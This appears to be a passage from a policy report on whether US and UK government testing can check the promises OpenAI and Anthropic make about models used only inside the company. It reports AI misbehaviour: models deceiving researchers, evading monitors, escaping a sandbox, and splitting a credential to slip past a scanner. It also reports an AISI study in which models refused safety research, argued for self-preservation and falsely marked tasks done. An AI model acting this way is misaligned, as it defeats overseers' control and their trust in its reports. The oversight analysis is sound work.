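The share is zero in the last row however long staff use the model, because the window never opens without a planned release.

Coverage of Mythos Preview would probably have been lower than 71%. The developer may submit a model late, and testers need time to set up. Some employees also had the model before 24 February, which lengthens the internal period. If a research team had started real work two weeks before that date, for instance, coverage would fall to 30 days out of 56, or 54%.

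The percentage also weights all days equally, though the first ones probably matter most. The 12 uncovered days come at the start, when the company has the least experience of how the model behaves with access to its systems. Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review took place before those 12 days, so a government tester arriving on 8 March would have missed it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a cancelled release affects this calculation. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. It dropped the plan after internal testing found that the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Summarising a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had not followed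 instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

These accounts show that OpenAI was testing the model internally, but not whether staff used it for ordinary work, when they first got it, or whether they kept using it after the cancellation. Staff would have had a clear reason to use it, though that is not evidence that they did. OpenAI expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra in handling tasks without human help, which is what an engineering team wants from an internal agent. The same ability would make the reported failures more dangerous if the model had access to the company's code.

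It is also unknown whether any government tested the model. A planned October release would have been enough to open the 30-day window. If the launch to partners and the public was planned for 1 October, the window would have opened on 1 September, and any planned date before 29 October would have opened it before Gangwar's article appeared on 29 September. So the US government could have had the model for several weeks, if OpenAI had volunteered it and the framework was already operating. A British test in September seems less likely, because the White House asked OpenAI that month to hold new models back from UK AISI until American testers had finished.

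OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problems itself and stopping the launch. But cancelling the launch removed the event that triggers most government testing. If staff kept using the model, it became an internal-only model with known alignment problems, and no published term of the US order would have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

### The case that the gap is small

There are good reasons to think that government testers miss less than this suggests. If a developer releases every model within 30 days of giving it to staff, a 30-day window can cover the whole period of internal use before release. Commercial pressure encourages companies to release models quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Frequent launches make it harder to hold each model back for long, though they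 do not prove that delays are short, since a company can work on several models at once.

Internal models may also be closely related to the ones on sale. If the internal lead is two months of progress, testing the latest public model still reveals a good deal about what staff are using. The period Brinton studied may have been unusual, because it begins with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally. A period with ordinary releases could show a smaller lead.

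This argument works better for general ability than for particular risks. The index averages over hundreds of benchmarks, so a lead of 5 points could hide a much larger jump in one skill. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking ability, which a test of the company's previous public model could not have measured. Similar scores also don't help anyone check whether the company reviewed an internal model before staff used it, or which systems it let the model access.

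The gap in ability between internal and public models may also grow. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that as progress speeds up, a release delay of the same number of months will mean a larger gap. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen, because preparing a model for the public requires filters, legal work and extra training, which slow the company's own research. A leading developer might then decide that reaching the next model sooner is worth more than the revenue from selling the current one.

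Revenue has so far given companies a strong reason to release their models, and Patel's forecast is based on incentives rather than measured delays. Brinton's figures cover seven months at one company, which is too short to settle whether the lead is growing.

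## Listing what safety frameworks promise about internal use

A developer's promises about internal use are usually spread across its safety framework, the reports that the framework requires, and non-binding blog posts. To check a promise, a reader needs to know what triggers it, what the developer must then do, how firm the wording is, and what evidence would show that the developer kept it.

The relevant commitments cover six areas: testing before or during internal use, safeguards and monitoring, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), duties once AI starts to automate AI research, internal sign-off, and pausing work or notifying a government.

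### The main documents

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The two are in neighbouring columns of one table, so it is easy to mistake a recommendation for a promise. For example, "monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally" is a recommendation, while Anthropic's own plan is to describe its monitoring practices in its Risk Reports.

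Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High threshold for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold for models that create a new kind of risk. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

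OpenAI has a separate document for California and EU rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to define its own approach, including where its practices go beyond the law.

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current practices in separate parts on research, internal deployment and external deployment. The document is useful evidence of what OpenAI was doing in November, but a description of current practice is weaker than a promise to continue it, so it makes sense to record the two separately.

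### A worked example: Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's policy contains a rule written specifically for internal models. It can be taken apart in five steps.

1. **Find the operative words.** Anthropic "will publish an analysis of an individual model's relevant risks" within 30 days of "determining that we have an internally deployed model" that meets two conditions. The model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and those risks significantly exceed those of every model that Anthropic has already analysed in public.
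2. **Identify the trigger.** The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model meets the conditions. The first day of internal use does not start them.
3. **Identify the action.** Anthropic must publish an analysis of the risks. It does not have to stop using the model, restrict it or give it to an outside tester.
4. **Judge the wording.** "Will publish" is firm and the deadline is exact. "Significantly exceed" is a judgement that Anthropic makes itself.
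5. **List the evidence.** A checker would need the date of the determination and the date of publication. To catch a missed determination, the checker would also need a list of internal models, the dates when staff began using them, and Anthropic's reasons for deciding that any of them did not qualify.

The public can see only the publication date, unless Anthropic discloses more. The hidden dates can affect whether Anthropic has to publish its analysis before it announces a model. If the current rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic had made its determination on 24 February, the first day of wide internal use, the analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. If Anthropic had made the determination on 8 March instead, the analysis would not have been due until 7 April, the day it published the system card anyway, and no early disclosure would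 have been needed.

Anthropic may well make these determinations quickly. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment, and that review would be a natural time to make them. But the rule doesn't link the determination to that review.

One strength of the rule is that small internal improvements can add up to a significant one, because Anthropic must compare each internal model with those it has analysed publicly. If it compared each model only with its internal predecessor, each improvement might be too small to reach the threshold.

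### The main commitments compared

The same method gives the following list for the two developers. The "wording" column records how much room the text leaves.

| Kind and developer | Trigger | Action promised | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: OpenAI | Deploying an internal agent that substantially advances capabilities | Test it first | Firm, but OpenAI decides which agents count | Dated results and first day of use |
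| Testing: Anthropic | A Risk Report that covers the model | Report the evaluation results | Firm, but use can come first | Test dates and first day of use |
| Monitoring: OpenAI | High hacking ability and "large-scale internal deployment" | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Firm, but "large-scale" has no number | Access lists, safeguards report and monitoring logs |
| Monitoring: Anthropic | A practice described in a Risk Report | Keep to it, or track and report changes | Firm, with a choice | Logs and a record of changes |
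| Weights: OpenAI | High ability in any category | Security controls during development | Firm | Security audit |
| Weights: Anthropic | Ability to help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve current protections | Firm, but details may change | Security audits over time |
| AI research: OpenAI | Fully automated AI research | Halt development until standards exist | Firm | Training logs and dated standards |
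| AI research: Anthropic | Full replacement of research staff, or doubled progress that AI plausibly drives | Central logs, alignment checks, security projects and reviewed Risk Reports | Firm, but parts are hard to measure | Log coverage and published reviews |
| Sign-off: OpenAI | A report on capabilities or safeguards | An internal group advises and leadership decides | Firm on procedure | Dated advice and decision |
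| Sign-off: Anthropic | A Risk Report, or a "relevant" development or deployment decision | Senior executives approve it | Firm, but "relevant" is undefined | Approvals dated before use |
| Pausing: OpenAI | Critical hacking or biological ability | Halt development until standards exist | Firm | Training logs and dated standards |
| Pausing: Anthropic | A clear lead over competitors, or competitors with strong safety measures | Delay work as needed | Depends on Anthropic's view of its competitors | Competitor assessments and decision records |

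### Testing before and during internal use

OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they represent a substantial increase in what the most capable systems can do. OpenAI must test a covered agent before deployment and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The rule for public products is broader and covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. An internal model that is only modestly better than the last one, or that staff do not run as an agent, may therefore be exempt. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

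OpenAI also promises to test a snapshot during development if its forecasts suggest a possible severe risk before release. This could bring a model under the framework before anyone uses it for work, but that depends on the company's forecast.

Even a developer that runs every promised test can miss serious problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. That response was sensible, but it depended on staff noticing the failures during real use. Proof that a developer ran its tests should therefore not count as proof that internal use was safe.

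Anthropic's policy does not require a test before internal use. The 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview was a company practice. The policy does require a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model it covers. A report must cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model's misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, reports must cover any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

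Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic then takes the full six months to publish the next report, almost seven months could pass before a report covers a model that staff started using the day after that date. The 30-day rule can shorten this delay, but only once Anthropic has decided that the model qualifies. The next report must also discuss internal deployment decisions that the reports would otherwise miss, including whether those decisions still look reasonable.

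An older version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, had a stricter timetable. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Neither trigger depended on a release, and version 3.4 has no equivalent to either.

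Failures are easier to spot when a company promises to test by an exact deadline rather than "regularly". In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once completed evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It attributes the delay to work on better testing methods and considers the added risk minimal.

### Safeguards and monitoring

OpenAI's clearest promise about internal safeguards concerns models capable of hacking. If a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". These could include limits on what the model can access, or checks on its actions by humans and other AI systems. The framework does not define "large-scale" by number of users, computing power or permissions. If a small team gave a model access to very sensitive systems, it could be unclear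 whether the requirement applied.

The other two categories have weaker internal safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for biological and chemical weapons only before external deployment, and it requires only security controls for AI self-improvement. The self-improvement requirement is surprising, since a model that speeds up AI research gets much of its use inside the company.

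*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The author also considers the framework a weak commitment because it rarely specifies how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI promises a report on each safeguard's effectiveness and the remaining risk. But it describes its examples of suitable safeguards as illustrations, so there is no fixed list to check the company's actions against.

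Part of OpenAI's framework could fill the gap. In connection with models' ability to carry out long tasks alone, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards for models that reach High in any category. But it lists the report under "Potential response", which is weaker than a requirement.

OpenAI's November account is more concrete. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, a figure that an outsider with access could test in a drill. These measures apply to training and research, though, and do not establish how quickly OpenAI can stop a model its engineers already use for ordinary work.

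Anthropic instead describes its safeguards in a Risk Report and promises either to maintain them or to track and report noteworthy changes. The August report has an appendix on monitoring internal use. Its headings include automated checks of past activity, reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers (programs that detect particular behaviour) that can block a model's actions.

This promise gives outsiders a way to check Anthropic's description, which OpenAI's November account does not. But Anthropic could drop a safeguard and still keep the promise by reporting the change later. Under the policy, Anthropic need only make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. An outsider checking whether a monitor was running on a given day would need Anthropic's internal records, because the next public report might be months away.

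### Protection of unreleased weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, whether or not the developer has released it. Promises to protect weights therefore tend to cover internal models better than promises about product safeguards do.

OpenAI requires High-standard security controls once a model reaches the High threshold in any of its three categories. These controls apply during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. A public launch would do little to help anyone check this promise, because they would need to know when OpenAI identified the capability and which controls protected the weights on that date.

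Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards from earlier versions of its policy, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For more dangerous abilities, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND. Its own plan for fully automated research is to fund and complete ambitious security projects, which it could do without reaching SL4.

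In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the few employees who might steal a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. That argument is reasonable for weapons, where the company worried about many users getting around its filters. It is less reassuring for internal-only models, because only employees have ordinary access to them.

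### Thresholds for automating AI research

The two companies set very different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It is also met if three conditions hold together: AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the previous rate; AI is plausibly responsible for much of that increase; and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Helping researchers write code twice as fast would not be enough, because doubling their productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

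A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate research. Signs of this would be a research agent better than any human scientist, or generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

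Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of overall progress, and OpenAI's is about a fivefold speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, which would be just under Anthropic's threshold and less than half of OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines and measure progress differently.

OpenAI promises a stricter response than Anthropic does, but Anthropic's starts earlier. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Anthropic does not promise an automatic halt. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour and unusual training data. It also plans alignment assessments, stronger tests of its safeguards, and Risk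 Reports with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic has already said it has met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing to US financial regulators from 10 November 2026 in which the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says this model has not met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about the company's progress and the other is about one model.

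The difference affects which duties apply. Anthropic's plans for logs and alignment checks are tied to the threshold. But the policy calls a model "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold. That term triggers the minimum requirement for outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and it also appears in the promises to delay development. Read literally, the policy could let Anthropic accept that it has met the threshold as a company without triggering those duties, because no single model has met it. But the policy also states that the threshold is meant to match its definition of highly capable models, which supports the opposite reading. A checker should ask Anthropic which reading it uses.

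On 30 November, Anthropic added a promise specific to internal research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the wait an experiment and a "first small step". According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

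The 14-day rule is one of the internal commitments best suited to checking, because it has a clear trigger and does not depend on a release. Checking it would require the date training ended and logs of what staff did with the model. But the wait does not apply to safety research, ordinary product work or, on a literal reading, snapshots used before training ends. The rule may also delay wide use by less than 14 days, since staff might have needed some of that time for testing anyway.

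Häggström considers the promise far too weak. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway AI self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude models. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Whether that delay is useful depends on what Anthropic does with it, and the promise does not require the company to complete any particular test before each wait ends.

### Internal review and sign-off

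At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company.

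Neither arrangement gives an outsider a vote on internal deployment. Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with the risks from other companies' models. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy does not specify whether every new internal model counts as one.

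To confirm that someone approved an internal model before staff began using it, a checker needs a recorded decision that identifies the snapshot, its permissions and the date. A Risk Report that executives approve in August does not prove that anyone had approved a model when staff began using it in June. The general rule that executives must sign off on risk is too broad to provide that record.

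Anthropic makes some of this easier to check. It promises to give complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report violations, and hire an outside reviewer about once a year to assess whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could compare approval dates with deployment dates. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right executive approved a model without judging whether the approval was wise.

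OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendations, within limits for sensitive information. It promises to publish test results for "major deployments", a phrase that does not clearly include a model used only inside the company.

### Pausing work and notifying governments

OpenAI's promise to halt development was tested in August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold.

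The pause is good evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously, but it does not establish that the company kept this exact promise, because pausing the largest planned run is different from halting all further development of Astra. Checking this would require knowing when OpenAI first had evidence of Critical ability, whether work on Astra continued after that, and when the company specified the required safeguards. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August, with the preliminary evidence already public, it was still preparing the update.

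Anthropic's current promises to delay development depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures before going ahead. Neither condition applies in a close race with a competitor that lacks strong safety measures, so the policy allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it.

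Anthropic has recently slowed down voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. Delaying training means staff get a new model later, but pausing general release, by itself, lets them keep using the models they already have and lengthens the period of internal use before release.

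*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's new voluntary actions as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, they should be listed separately from the commitments in its policy.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the main text of OpenAI's framework promises to tell a government that a dangerous internal model exists. Anthropic will share policy recommendations with policymakers if models could help create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. If it confirms a policy violation that creates a material safety risk, it must notify its board and "may" notify the public. Separate legal duties can require more.

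### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other developers' frameworks from 2025 had some of the same differences. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework, which had applied to external launches, to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. The company also stated an aim to share information with government authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That is closer to a promise to notify them than anything in Anthropic's policy, though "aim" is weaker than "will".

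In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not mitigate the model's critical risks, and to limit access to a small number of experts. In its own framework that month, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Both promises could apply before release. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set numerical limits for deployment, such as how often a model answers restricted questions, but no separate limits for internal use.

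Frameworks change often. Anthropic alone put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. Anyone checking whether a company kept a promise needs the version that applied at the time, since a later version could make an old decision look better or worse than it was.

### How coverage of internal use has changed

Anthropic's coverage has widened in some ways and narrowed in others. In its original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still required the company to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels if it could not immediately provide the necessary safeguards.

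The 2024 version's ASL-3 deployment standard also explicitly required access controls and monitoring for internal users, while products for the general public had to pass intensive attack tests. Version 3.4 does not repeat this rule for internal use. The rule may still apply through the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections, but the summary of those protections does not mention internal use.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the general promise to pause with the conditional promises about competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against firm promises to monitor internal models or test them before use, because those would weaken the company's competitive position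 less.

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which the current policy extends to some internal models. Later versions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and refined the rule on extra reports between regular ones. The August report already covered internal systems, since its contents list includes notes on unreleased models and discusses a system identified only as "Model 2".

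Version 3.4 weakened some of these promises. It allowed the coverage date to fall up to 30 days before publication, and it promised to show complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified that the threshold for automated research does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research without triggering the threshold.

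OpenAI has been moving towards earlier checks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply before internal deployment, whether or not the model was released. But OpenAI wrote that such documentation "should be required", described full safety cases as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

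## Matching the promises to the tests: what falls outside

Under their published terms, the US and UK testing arrangements do not let a government fully check any of the six kinds of commitment that developers make about internal use. Testers can gather part of the evidence for three of them. They can gather none for the other three, which are promises about the company's conduct, because tests examine only the model's behavior.

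The table below assumes that the developer submits the model. "Reached" means testers could confirm that the developer kept its promise. "Partly reached" means they could check some of it, and "not reached" means they could not determine from testing whether the developer kept it.

| Commitment | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before or during internal use | Partly reached: CAISI can compare the developer's national-security results with its own, but cannot tell when the developer ran its tests | Partly reached: the government can measure hacking ability, but nothing else | Partly reached: AISI can compare results on dangerous abilities and alignment, but cannot tell when the developer ran its tests |
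| Safeguards and monitoring | Not reached: developers often remove safeguards for CAISI, and a test on its systems does not involve the company's monitors | Not reached: the benchmark measures what a model can do, not who watches it | Partly reached: AISI has attacked some companies' internal monitors, but cannot tell whether they cover all internal use |
| Protection of weights | Not reached: a test may show that the duty applies, but not how the company stores the files | Not reached: the order's security terms concern the government's access, not the developer's own storage | Not reached: attacking a model does not reveal who could copy its files |
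| Duties once AI automates research | Not reached: research automation is not among CAISI's usual subjects, and the company keeps the logs | Not reached: the benchmark does not measure research ability | Partly reached: AISI can compare alignment results with its own, but cannot see logs or confirm a halt |
| Internal sign-off | Not reached: an executive's approval leaves no trace in the model | Not reached: the NSA's director judges the model, not the company's decisions | Not reached: a model's behaviour does not reveal who approved its use |
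| Pausing work or notifying a government | Not reached: testers cannot see whether training has stopped | Not reached: a submission reveals that a model exists, not whether work on it has stopped | Not reached: a snapshot does not reveal whether the company trained later ones |

No pairing is rated "reached", and only five of the 18 are rated "partly reached". Some ratings might improve if the secret terms became public. But a government could also check a promise without the public learning the result. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, makes the government's access to models subject to nondisclosure requirements.

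Tests are more useful for finding out whether a duty applies. OpenAI's promise to secure a model's weights, for example, takes effect when the model reaches the High threshold in any category. If CAISI found that a model was excellent at hacking and OpenAI had rated it below High, that would be a good reason to question the rating. Without that outside measurement, a developer could avoid a duty by underestimating its model. But this only works for thresholds based on one model's abilities. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on how fast the company's models are improving overall, which nobody can measure by testing a single release candidate.

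Promises to notify a government are unusual because the government doesn't need a test to know what a company has told it. But it can't know whether the company left out another model it should have reported.

### Three reasons a promise falls outside

The simplest reason a promise goes unchecked is that the developer never submits the model for testing. A model used only inside the company has no release to trigger testing, so even promises that a test could easily help to check go unchecked. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal models, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

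A developer may also submit a model for government testing only after its staff have started using it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that staff cannot use a model until it passes. A UK government spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested Astra before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). That does not show whether AISI had the model before OpenAI's staff did. If AISI got access later, its testing could not have influenced the decision to let staff use the model.

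Finally, the promise may concern the company's conduct. In the same overview, OpenAI also lists stricter isolation of its models, encryption of saved snapshots, and monitoring of everything the models do, including their written reasoning. In August 2026, eWeek reported that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. If two companies ran identical copies of a model and only one kept promises like these, both copies would get the same scores on every government test, and no one could tell from the scores which company had kept its word.

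Earlier access would solve the problem of late submission, but it would not let testers check a company's conduct. If a government had received Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day wide internal use began at Anthropic, its testers could have examined the same snapshot that staff were using. But whether they received it that day or a month earlier, they could not have determined from the model whether Anthropic had carried out its 24-hour review, which systems staff had connected the model to, or whether the monitors were running.

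Earlier access also doesn't help with a model that the developer never submits. A government would have to make internal use itself the trigger for testing, which would also deal with late submission. To check the developer's conduct, it would need access lists, monitoring logs, dated approvals, or staff who were willing to talk. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The published testing arrangements don't place a comparable government inspector at any frontier AI company.

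Monitoring promises are partly testable, which is why AISI's rating for them is higher. Testers can attack a monitor and count how much bad behaviour gets past it, but only the company's records can show whether it runs the monitor on all internal work. Even testing the monitor is difficult. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack strategy can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

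### What a release candidate reveals about internal use

The best argument that all this matters less is that staff often already use the release candidate, or something very close to it. A model's abilities come mostly from its weights, which are the same wherever the model runs. If a government finds in September that a model can write working exploits, it has also learned something about the model that engineers were using in August. The tested model is closer to the one staff use when testers get a version with fewer safeguards, which NIST says CAISI often does.

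Some evidence suggests that nearby snapshots behave alike. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used the released Claude Opus 4.5 for one comparison because the pre-release snapshot was unavailable. They expected this to make little difference, since the two versions had given very similar results on other measures of whether a model can recognise a test.

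That comparison covered two versions close to release, but staff may have started with a much earlier one. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems also change more continuously than public products, because no customers depend on a stable version. A company can keep training an internal model on private data and connecting it to other systems. After a few rounds, an old test result may describe a model that nobody at the company still uses.

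Two versions of the same model can allow very different uses if their safeguards differ. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, so a good result for Fable 5's safeguards provides no assurance about Mythos 5. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. A government could have tested the public set-up, found good results and still missed the danger inside the company.

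Permissions are a bigger problem for the argument because some failures appear only when a model has real work to do. OpenAI saw this with the long-running model whose internal use it paused in 2026. During one internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up at that point.

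In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. Individual steps can look harmless, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's own tests had missed this kind of behaviour, and a government with a few weeks and no access to the company's systems would probably have missed it too. The government could do better next time if OpenAI shared the tests it built from these failures.

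Tests that measure only hacking ability, like the US order's benchmark, reveal even less about internal risk. A low score may be reassuring for a public product, where the model would have to break into something to do serious damage. Inside the company, staff may give the same model permission to edit training code, which it could then sabotage without any hacking skill.

The argument is therefore strong for abilities, especially when testers receive a recent snapshot without safeguards. It is weaker for behaviour, which depends on the task and the surroundings. It does not help at all with promises about the company's conduct, since even a perfect copy of the internal model would not contain approvals or access lists.

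### UK AISI's simulated AI company

Government testers cannot easily watch a model at work inside its developer, so UK AISI has tried simulating the workplace. It first published the results in November 2025. Souly and colleagues studied whether a model working as a research assistant at a frontier AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

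They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator. The evaluator wrote the messages from the supposed human colleague and made up the results whenever the tested model ran a command or opened a file. It could also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, for example if the tested model refused or seemed to suspect a test.

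To make this more realistic, AISI built a simulated version of Claude Code as it might look inside Anthropic. The researchers studied the requests that the public version sends to Anthropic's servers and copied its tools and working patterns. They then varied four things about each task:

- **The purpose of the research.** Some tasks concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. Others were routine, such as improving a model's mathematics.
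- **The activity.** The model might generate training data, summarise experiments, or choose monitors to flag suspicious traffic.
- **The threat of replacement.** The model being changed was either the tested model itself or a different one.
- **Autonomy.** The tested model either worked with a simulated user or completed the task alone.

In every task, the model had opportunities to do poor work on purpose. An AI grader looked for signs of this and flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged all of those false alarms. In most cases, the model had given reasonable grounds for a choice that was not the best one. AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

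Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with safety research, sometimes arguing that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances or that a model should not be involved in its own training. The purpose of the research affected the refusal rate most, while removing the threat of replacement made no overall difference. When they worked alone, both models often marked a task as finished without attempting it, although they sometimes started work after two or three reminders.

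AISI staff saw the same behaviour in real work when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text for this study, on the grounds that the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. This is only an anecdote, but it is a rare case in which researchers could compare the simulation with ordinary use, and the model behaved the same way in both.

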